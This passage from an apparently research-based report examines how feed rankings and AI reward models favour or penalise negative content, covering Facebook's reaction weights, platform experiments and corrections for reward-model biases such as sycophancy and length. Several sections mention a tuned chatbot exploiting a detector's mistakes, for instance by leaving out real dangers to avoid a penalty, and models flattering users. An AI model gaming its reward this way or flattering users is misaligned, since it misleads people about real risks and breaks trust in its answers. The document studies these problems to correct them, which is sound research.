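For each pair, the researchers would calculate two numbers:

voters' leaning = log(votes for the negative version / votes for the other version)

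reward's leaning = reward of the negative version − reward of the other version

People's leaning and a reward model's leaning are in the same units under the Bradley–Terry rule. If 47% of people choose the alarming version, their leaning is −0.12, and a reward model with the same leaning has learned their preference accurately. If the model's leaning is −0.5 instead, it scores the pair as though only 38% of people would choose the alarming version. Tuning a chatbot at β = 0.1 would make this error much larger. A chatbot that started out writing both versions equally often would end up writing the alarming one 23% of the time with the accurate reward, and less than 1% of the time with the exaggerated one.

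With 500 pairs and 20 votes on each, the average human preference would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, even if preferences typically varied by ten points from pair to pair. That is small enough to distinguish 47% from 50%. To find out where a reward model's leaning comes from, the researchers could train several reward models on the same votes, each from a different base model, and score the pairs at intervals during training. If the leanings started apart and converged on the voters' leaning, the votes would be the main influence. If they stayed apart, the base models would still be contributing.

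Nobody appears to have published this audit. Reber and colleagues scored rewritten answers with reward models but didn't collect votes on them, and Zhou and colleagues controlled for quality but included no threat condition. Writing the pairs needn't be expensive, since GPT-4o's two rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost roughly $60. Most of the money would go to checking the facts and paying people for 10,000 votes.

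## Changing what content feeds reward and what it costs

A platform can make its feed less hostile by changing the weights in its ranking formula, moving hostile posts down, giving extreme users less influence, or adding survey answers and quality ratings. In most experiments so far, such changes had little effect on how much people used the platform. The main exception was an experiment that hid toxic posts completely, which led people to spend about 9% less time on Facebook. Someone also has to decide which posts should lose visibility, and some angry or frightening posts deserve an audience.

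### Facebook's weight for anger

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, drew on internal documents to show how much each reaction counted in the ranking of posts. The table gives the weights as multiples of a like:

| Period | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|
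| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Facebook gave reactions a high weight because they take slightly more effort than a like, and posts with many reactions tended to keep people on the site. One employee warned that this could favor controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation about politics and health, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Employees proposed lower weights for some reactions that year, but the company decided to value all emotions equally. It reversed that decision in 2020, after further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

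An angry reaction can express disapproval of a post, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once encouraged a user to use it that way. Yet until September 2020, Facebook's formula counted it in favor of showing people more of the same. A negative weight, like the one X gives to "not interested", would have counted every angry reaction as a complaint about the post. But many people click "angry" because the news itself is outrageous, and they may be glad that someone reported it.

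In *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, the technology blog Techdirt objected that the newspaper's headline would make readers think Facebook had valued anger above happiness, when all five reactions had the same weight. (Techdirt also says that only anger's weight fell to 4 in 2018, whereas Merrill and Oremus report that all five did.) The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the ranking.

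The usage figures support the critics. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. With a weight of 5 for each reaction, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. But a small share can determine how particular posts rank, because angry reactions are concentrated on some posts and absent from most.

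### How one weight reorders two posts

Suppose Facebook predicts that a wedding photo will get 40 likes and 4 loves from every 1,000 viewers, and that a rumor about a local school will get 20 likes and 10 angry reactions. With a weight of 5 for each reaction, the scores are

photo: 40 + 4 × 5 = 60

rumor: 20 + 10 × 5 = 70

The rumor ranks first. If Facebook changes only the weight for anger, from 5 to 0, the rumor's score drops to 20 and the photo ranks first. The order switches once the weight falls below 4.

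Other signals can undo the change. Facebook weighted replies at up to 30 times a like. At that weight, if the rumor also drew two replies per 1,000 viewers and the photo drew none, the rumor would gain 60 points and return to the top without any credit for anger. Facebook addressed this separately in 2021, when it stopped raising political posts in the feed for their predicted comments and shares, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review by academics and platform employees.

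A penalty can also be too small to matter. Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post it considered harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

After Facebook set the weight for anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one document, people's activity on the site was unaffected, and Merrill and Oremus concluded that there had been no trade-off. However, the weight had already fallen from 5 to 1.5, so the final step was small, and "angry" was the least used reaction. Facebook also raised the weights for "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments at the same time, so it is hard to attribute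 the improvement to the anger change alone. The article doesn't give the size of the improvement or the length of the test.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a more selective correction without X's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that expressed at least four. During the first three days, when nobody's feed changed, flagged posts made up a third of the political posts people saw and about a tenth of all posts.

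For the next seven days, the team ran two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, about 85 per person per day, and people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it inserted about 11 a day that had appeared in other participants' feeds, and people saw 23% more. Short surveys within the feed asked people how they felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100:

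| Emotion | Change with fewer hostile posts | Change with more hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Calm and excitement didn't clearly change. The two experiments had effects of similar size even though one changed people's exposure far more than the other. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* suggests the effects may have been similar because the inserted posts were fewer but more intense.

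The emotional effects didn't show up in a survey after the experiment, and Piccardi and colleagues think they were probably short-lived. But the survey asked how often people had felt each emotion over the previous week, on a five-point scale, so it may have been too coarse to detect them. People's feelings about the other party still differed. On a 100-point scale, those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated its supporters 2.1 points warmer, and those who had seen more rated them 2.5 points colder.

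The researchers found no measurable effect on the number of daily sessions. People shown fewer hostile posts averaged 1.49 sessions, compared with 1.53 in their control group, and people shown more averaged 1.53, compared with 1.65. These figures are a weak test of whether people would gradually use X less if their feed were calmer, because the researchers had told participants to use X every day and paid them $20 for finishing.

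ScienceBlog reports that in the version later published in *Science*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged with what they saw at a slightly higher rate. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes a slight fall in engagement. People may have opened X about as often and left a little sooner. The 2024 version had found no clear difference in time spent, so the decline in use is probably small, at least over a week.

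In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello cautioned that the experiment took place during a heated election and included only people who used X in a browser and were willing to install the extension. The team had also excluded people who saw little political content. The same correction would remove less from a feed about gardening, and its drawbacks would probably be smaller there too.

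### Hiding toxic posts altogether

In the experiment described in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2025), a browser extension hid toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports that daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%. The users' own posts also became less toxic, a benefit to other people that a measure of time spent would not capture.

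Several differences could explain why this correction reduced engagement more than the one on X. The extension hid posts instead of moving them down, covered all kinds of toxic language and ran for much longer. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found that toxicity makes people curious, and concluded that more engagement doesn't necessarily mean people are better off. If people had been reading quarrels out of curiosity and regretting it, they may have been better off spending less time on Facebook, although the company still loses advertising revenue.

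The platforms' rankings kept selecting as many toxic posts as before, even for people who no longer interacted with them. The researchers had thought these people might start to receive fewer. Simply no longer seeing such posts may therefore not change what the ranking selects for a user. Blocking or clicking "not interested" provides a clearer signal.

### Giving extreme users less influence

Another option is to change whose responses and posts count, without scoring emotion. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady et al. (2026) tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets people use feeds built by third parties. According to Kellogg Insight, they randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. One imitated the engagement-based rankings of large platforms, one was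 chronological, and one limited the influence of politically extreme users.

After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one. The feed that limited extreme users showed less toxic content and fewer political, moral and emotional posts than the engagement-based feed, although the researchers hadn't designed it to remove any of these. People also said they enjoyed Bluesky more with this feed than with the engagement-based one, and they didn't get bored and leave.

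Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with the hostile or moralizing posts, even when the ranking promoted them. A small group of very active users can cause hostility to be rewarded even when most people don't favor it. Suppose 95 of 100 users each have a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 5% chance of liking a hostile one, and the other five always like the hostile post and never the calm one. The calm post gets 9.5 likes on average and the hostile one gets 9.75. A ranking that adds up everyone's likes therefore puts the hostile post first, even though 95% of the users prefer the calm one. Limiting the influence of the other five would reverse the order.

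Because the study was a Registered Report, referees reviewed the plan before the results were in, so the researchers had little room to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. The comparison with real platforms is less certain because the team built its own engagement-based feed. Large companies combine engagement with many other signals, so a commercial feed might be harder to beat. Northwestern University also describes the result more cautiously, as a reduction in divisive content that didn't hurt users' overall experience.

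Limiting extreme users has a drawback that enjoyment ratings don't measure. A person with unusual political views may be the first to report a real abuse, but would lose reach along with people who just insult their opponents. The ranking also needs a definition of "extreme", and an opinion far from the average in one decade may be ordinary in the next.

### Six months on three platforms

The largest recent test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found that changing people's feeds can bring a loss on one platform and a gain on another. It randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. The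 other three added news from credible sources, political posts likely to interest both parties, or posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

Across all five alternatives, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Their hostility toward the other party fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and their well-being didn't measurably change. Stray and colleagues concluded that such changes needn't conflict with a business that depends on engagement.

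However, people also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, which differs from the Bluesky result. Someone who opens Facebook to see friends may not welcome extra news or political posts, however constructive. Only one of the five alternatives directly lowered hostile posts, so the combined figures don't isolate the downsides of removing negativity. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people who disliked the new feed could have moved some of their browsing to their phones.

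### Quality ratings and long-term use

The simplest correction is to stop ranking by predicted engagement, but users then spend less time on the platform. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over the following three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of posts those users saw from untrustworthy sources also rose, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the chronological feed lacked the quality ratings used in the usual ranking.

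A quality rating is a score that doesn't depend on who is viewing the post. It may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their judgements, or a rule such as lowering sites that rely on clickbait. Two company experiments suggest that such ratings cost some activity at first and increase it later:

| Experiment | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality ratings for some users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
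| YouTube lowered "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and rose by three months |

Companies usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both of these cases, a test that short would probably have made the quality ratings look like a mistake, and it could do the same to a correction for negativity.

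These experiments targeted clickbait and trashy material, which only partly overlaps with negative content. A sober report on a famine would score higher for quality than a cheerful hoax. The results therefore give some reason to expect that a less sensational feed will keep its users, but little evidence about whether a feed with less bad news would. The newer experiments on X, Facebook and Bluesky target hostility more directly, but none of them has followed users for two years.

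### What surveys add

Platforms can also ask people about individual posts, for instance whether a post was worth their time. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to that question to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Platforms can choose whom to survey at random, so a few very active users don't dominate the answers as they can with clicks.

But most people never answer a survey about most posts, so the platform has to predict their answers. One company told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. With that correlation, posts predicted to be one standard deviation better than average are, on average, only a fifth of a standard deviation better. A feed ranked by these predictions would achieve about a fifth of the improvement possible with everyone's real answers,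 which Milli and colleagues had for their simulated timeline. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model may predict answers well for cat videos but poorly for political posts.

Small changes in survey wording also affect people's answers. They often respond differently when asked whether a post makes *them* angry than when asked whether it would make *people* angry. On five-point scales, they tend to choose 4 or 5 for nearly everything, which may be why YouTube has offered a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

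Users' complaints can also help reduce negative content. In 2022 Facebook analysed a model that predicted whether a user would dismiss a post, for example by clicking the X in its corner. Using these predictions in the ranking raised people's ratings of whether posts were worth their time by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. But people gave negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions, and some users report or block posts they merely disagree with to hide them from others. Some platforms respond by capping the effect of complaints or giving less weight to users who misuse them.

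Several companies told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models predicted whether users kept coming back. The researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this, and the companies have an interest in presenting their rankings favorably. Public experiments on surveys and retention would be especially useful, because surveys come closest to measuring what people want on reflection.

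### Justified anger and true warnings

If the school rumor in the earlier example were instead an accurate report of lead in the school's water, with the same predicted reactions, its score would also fall from 70 to 20 when anger stopped counting. Facebook employees raised this problem. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another noted that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

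A bonus for accuracy could help. If the water report got 45 extra points for having a reliable source, it would reach 65 and rank above the wedding photo. But checking a claim takes time, and a warning is most useful before anyone has confirmed it. Rating sources by their record would be faster, though it would favor established newspapers over a parent with a test kit. A platform could also show the report only to families at the school, which would keep most of its benefit while alarming few other people.

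Facebook's 2020 weights did not penalize every negative emotion. A sad reaction counted for 2 and a laugh for 1.5, so a post about a death could still rank well. Equal weights would also have been a choice about how much to reward each emotion. When every reaction counted for 5, Facebook was in effect rewarding outrage as much as affection, and it had told the public only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

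A company that surveys its users still has discretion, because it picks the question. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to find a useful question, but it also means the survey partly reflected what the company already wanted to demote.

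Letting users set their own weights would return some of this power to them, but most such controls are used by only a few percent of people. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did. When it hid the counts by default and let people restore them, 35% left them hidden. If people treated a setting for angry posts the same way, the company's default would largely determine how much anger they saw.

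## Correcting reward models and what it costs

A platform can stop rewarding angry reactions by changing one number in its ranking formula, but what a reward model has learned about tone is spread across millions or billions of parameters. Developers can instead change the questions they ask raters, the pairs of answers they train on, or the model's final score. Each of these methods has reduced some bias in tests, but corrections have also overshot, removed useful information or caused a different fault in a chatbot. Most of the tests concern features such as length and flattery, so applying their results to negative content is partly inference.

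### Asking which answer is worse

The experiments on choosing and cancelling holidays suggest that people weigh features differently depending on the question, so asking raters which answer is worse may add information. If they weighed features the same way for both questions, it would add nothing, because whenever 60% of raters called an answer better, 40% would call it worse. Christian and colleagues warn that asking only for the better answer could undermine training against harmful answers.

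Suppose one answer has striking strengths and striking flaws, and another has few of either. If 60% of raters pick the first when asked which answer is better, and 60% also pick it when asked which is worse, a reward model trained equally on both questions scores the two answers the same. A reward model trained only on the usual question of which is better scores the first clearly higher, and tuning would then widen the gap.

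Anthropic has collected judgements of this kind. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful of two answers. The first batch of data had 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 in which people picked the more helpful answer. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the same procedure and adds that the researchers let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant.

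Asking crowdworkers to pick the worse answer had an unexpected drawback. The answer they picked also became the next turn of the conversation, so these conversations grew more harmful as they went on. The researchers believe this made it difficult to train a chatbot that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to continue conversations with the better answer. A developer could do this and still ask which answer is worse.

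In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) used only answers that people had labelled as bad, partly because people identify bad things more readily than good ones. Only making those answers less likely can ruin a chatbot, because the training gives it no example of what to write instead. The team avoided this by also training the chatbot toward answers it had generated itself, and reported that its answers were less harmful and of comparable quality.

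The question could backfire for negative content. A rater looking for faults may count a frightening sentence as one, even if it is true and useful, so the instructions would have to explain what "worse" means. Wording can matter a good deal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shifted average ratings by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. But the survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, and the shift was clear in just one pair.

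### Separating tone from accuracy

Raters can also answer two questions, one about which answer is more accurate and one about which has the better tone. The developer then trains a reward model on each set of votes and adds them up:

reward = accuracy reward + w × tone reward

Asking raters two questions lets the developer choose w, the weight on tone, and make it small enough that a pleasant tone never compensates for a dangerous mistake. With a single overall vote, the raters set w and nobody knows its value. Arena's regression tries to separate out the effect of tone after the vote, which is cheaper but relies on a statistical adjustment.

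Fact-checking is the main cost. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts much, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. One of the resulting reward models scored a fluent, subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. If raters don't check facts, their accuracy ratings measure how accurate an answer seems, and tone can influence that too. A developer could reduce this influence by rewriting answers in a uniform plain style before showing them to the accuracy raters.

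### Training pairs that break the link

Developers can also keep the original votes and add pairs in which a feature no longer helps an answer win. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

The researchers first measured how much reward models relied on each feature. For 100 questions per feature, they used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make two answers that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority of these judges on 39.4% of pairs. On average, the presence of more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models favored features that people slightly disliked.

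Some of this came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. But the reward models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the jargon pairs, so a modest preference for jargon in the votes may have become a much stronger one in the reward.

To correct this, the team used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer in existing pairs where neither answer had it. They then retrained the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples, so that it learns not to prefer a worse answer for its jargon.

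| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with people, all features | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Difference between models and people in how often they favored the feature | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Disagreement on list formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Disagreement on sycophancy | 40.6% | 44.4% |

Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the correction did little harm to general quality.

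Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and chose lists about as often. In the new pairs, only the losing answer had the feature, so training on them led the models to penalise it whether or not there was a bonus to remove. With 100 pairs per feature, chance may also explain part of the increases.

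A correction for valence should use balanced pairs. A developer could write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each in a calm and an alarming version. The training data would then include equal numbers of calm correct answers that beat alarming wrong ones and alarming correct answers that beat calm wrong ones. Someone would have to check that the rewriting hadn't changed the facts, and this would account for most of the expense.

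The neutral rewrites in *DynaCF* could help find the votes that most need this treatment, those where the winning answer would lose without its surface features. But if no valid rewrite exists, the method sets the pair's sensitivity to zero, as though tone had no influence. That could hide a bias against bad news, because a sentence such as "the cancer has spread" may have no neutral version with the same meaning.

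### How rater bias becomes a reward gap

Subtracting a penalty from the finished reward requires no new votes, but the penalty has to be the right size. Shapira and colleagues work out that size for sycophancy, using questions in which the user holds a false belief and each answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry rule fits the raters' votes, this gap equals their average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. If the rule fits badly, the gap and the average log-odds can even have opposite signs.

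Because the average is over log-odds, a few lopsided votes can outweigh many close ones. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes on nine of ten pairs and 1% on the tenth. It wins 54% of the votes overall, but its average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Weak tuning would reduce agreement slightly, even though raters usually favored it.

Raters might favor agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the question also votes on the answers. If they are right, having someone else vote would be a simple correction. It might also help with bad news, since a stranger may judge a worrying diagnosis more calmly than the patient does.

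To see how common the gap is, the team used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of answers increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others. A penalty is therefore unnecessary for most questions, at least if the aim is to stop tuning from increasing sycophancy.

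### The smallest sufficient penalty

Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among its correcting answers. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from every agreeing answer multiplies them by exp(−λ/β) as well. The two effects cancel when

λ* = β × log(m₁/m₀)

If this value is negative, tuning already reduces agreement, so the penalty is zero. This correction prevents tuning from increasing agreement on a question with the smallest possible change to the tuned model.

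If every agreeing answer scored 0.4 higher than every correcting one, the penalty would be 0.4 at any β. When rewards vary, the penalty needed can depend on β. Suppose correcting answers all score 0.5, while half of the agreeing answers score 0 and half score 1. The averages are equal, but the penalty has to be 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 0.1, because a lower β means stronger optimisation, which favors the highest scores. A penalty that works in a test with weaker optimisation can therefore be too small for the real training run.

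Even the right penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy that the starting model already had. Calculating a separate penalty for every question takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single shared penalty that keeps sycophancy from increasing on average, though it will be too large for some questions and too small for others. They haven't trained a chatbot with it.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a simpler version. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to score sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward, scaled so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward. A chatbot wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. Selecting with the original reward made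 the comments depend more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem, while selecting with the corrected reward made them depend less. Papadatos and Freedman caution that other researchers have found probes brittle.

### What the method would need for valence

The sycophancy penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so it doesn't discourage agreement with someone who is right. A penalty on alarm would likewise have to apply only when the danger is too low to justify a warning. That requires estimating the danger for each question, which is harder than finding the answer to a trivia question.

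It would also need a detector that recognises unwarranted alarm and keeps working while the chatbot is trained against it. Shapira and colleagues warn that tuning may exploit a detector's mistakes. If the detector mainly reacted to words such as "deadly", a chatbot could learn to frighten people in milder language, or to leave out deadly risks.

Finally, the starting model has to give warnings at roughly the right rate, because the penalty only restores that model's rate. If the starting model warns too often, the smallest penalty that restores its rate will preserve the excess warnings.

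### Biases that simple removal can fix

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from five reward models by editing the models' internal activity. To find the direction that represents hedging, for example, they took the difference between a model's average activity on hedged answers and on plain ones. They then subtracted the part of each answer's activity that lay along this direction before the model scored the answer.

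| Bias | Result of simple removal |
|---|---|
| Length | Clearly reduced |
| Penalty for expressing uncertainty | Reduced in all five models |
| Position of the right answer in a list | Clearly reduced in three models |
| Sycophancy | Couldn't be reduced without harming useful agreement or other costs |
| Preference for particular language models' writing styles | Too entangled with content for simple removal |

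The removals lowered general accuracy only slightly, if at all. The average score on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the earlier benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% for length, for position and for all three combined, and stayed at 70.1% for uncertainty.

The uncertainty result is encouraging for honest warnings because, after the correction, the models still tended to prefer a direct answer when they had ranked the answers correctly and a hedged one when they had ranked them wrongly. But the amount of correction mattered in a related test of how well each model's preferred confidence label correlated with whether it had picked the right answer. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where half the correction did no harm.

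Earlier attempts to reduce length bias also overcorrected. Several newer reward models were trained on data designed to prevent a preference for long answers, and they penalised long correct answers so heavily that they sometimes chose short wrong ones.

Sycophancy is harder to remove because agreement is often appropriate. When users suggested wrong answers to questions that reward models could otherwise get right, the models favored those answers 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without making the models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

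They didn't test valence, which may include both kinds of bias. Exclamation marks and harsh words could form a simple direction that is easy to remove. Whether an answer contains bad news is more like agreement, because bad news is sometimes the correct answer.

### An accurate warning and a soothing error

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is fine for a headache. One answer correctly warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist for an alternative. The other says there's nothing to worry about. The reward model gives the warning 2.0 and the error 1.2. A sentiment classifier gives them negativity scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the developer subtracts λ times that score:

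warning: 2.0 − 0.9λ

error: 1.2 − 0.1λ

The two are equal at λ = 0.8/0.8 = 1, and above that the error wins. If a chatbot starts out giving the two answers equally often, tuning at β = 0.1 has these effects:

| Penalty λ | Warning's reward | Error's reward | Share of warnings after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 | More than 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 50% |
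| 1.5 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 2% |

The classifier's score comes partly from the word "bleeding", which the answer can't leave out. Suppose that 0.6 of the warning's score comes from the danger it reports and 0.3 from its blunt wording, while the error's 0.1 comes entirely from wording. If the penalty covers only wording, the error earns more reward than the warning only when λ exceeds 4. A gentler warning with the same facts and a wording score of 0.1 would earn more than the error at any λ. The chatbot could then increase its reward by wording the warning gently, whereas a penalty on all negativity encourages it to withhold the danger.

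### When the reward already favors pleasantness

The right penalty also depends on which way the reward leans. Suppose the reward equals an answer's quality plus b for each unit of negativity, and that the warning's quality is 0.8 higher than the error's. A developer who has found that clicks favor negative content, with b = 0.5, subtracts a penalty of 0.5 and recovers the true quality. The next table shows what the same penalty does to other rewards:

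| Reward's leaning | b | Warning's lead before | Warning's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward negative content | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Toward pleasant content | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the last case, the raters' preference for pleasantness had already halved the warning's lead over the error, and the penalty removes the rest. Any larger penalty would put the error ahead. Shapira and colleagues' formula would avoid this mistake because it sets the penalty to zero when tuning already reduces the feature. To correct a bias toward pleasantness, the developer would have to penalise unwarranted reassurance. A general bonus for negativity would offset the bias on average, but it would also reward false alarms.

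Making a chatbot warmer can lead it to make more mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote 3,667 chatbot messages in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five language models on them. On questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the share of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and about 12 when they expressed sadness. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics showed little change, so a developer who relied on them would probably have missed the problem.

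Two models trained on cold, concise versions of the same messages did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on examples rather than penalizing negative tone, so the size of the effect may differ with such a penalty. But the comparison suggests that a developer who wants less alarming answers should aim for a plain tone instead of a warm one. It also shows that keeping the facts the same in the training examples doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will stay accurate when its tone changes.

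### Checking the tuned chatbot

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a small chatbot with a penalty on length. Its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Tuning without the penalty had neither effect. The researchers point out that penalizing length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favor confident answers anyway. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the drop in open-ended accuracy.

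Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can't reliably distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection or a shift to another bias, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. A chatbot tuned with the reward model may write answers unlike those in the collection, and the correction can behave differently on them. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to confirm that its correction had worked without side effects.

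One recommended test is to use the corrected reward to tune at least two different starting models, or to select among their answers, and then measure length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs. This takes more compute than scoring a fixed collection of answers, though best-of-N selection avoids a full training run. To test a penalty on alarming tone, a developer should also give the tuned chatbot questions with known risks and count how many real dangers it omits and how many false ones it raises.
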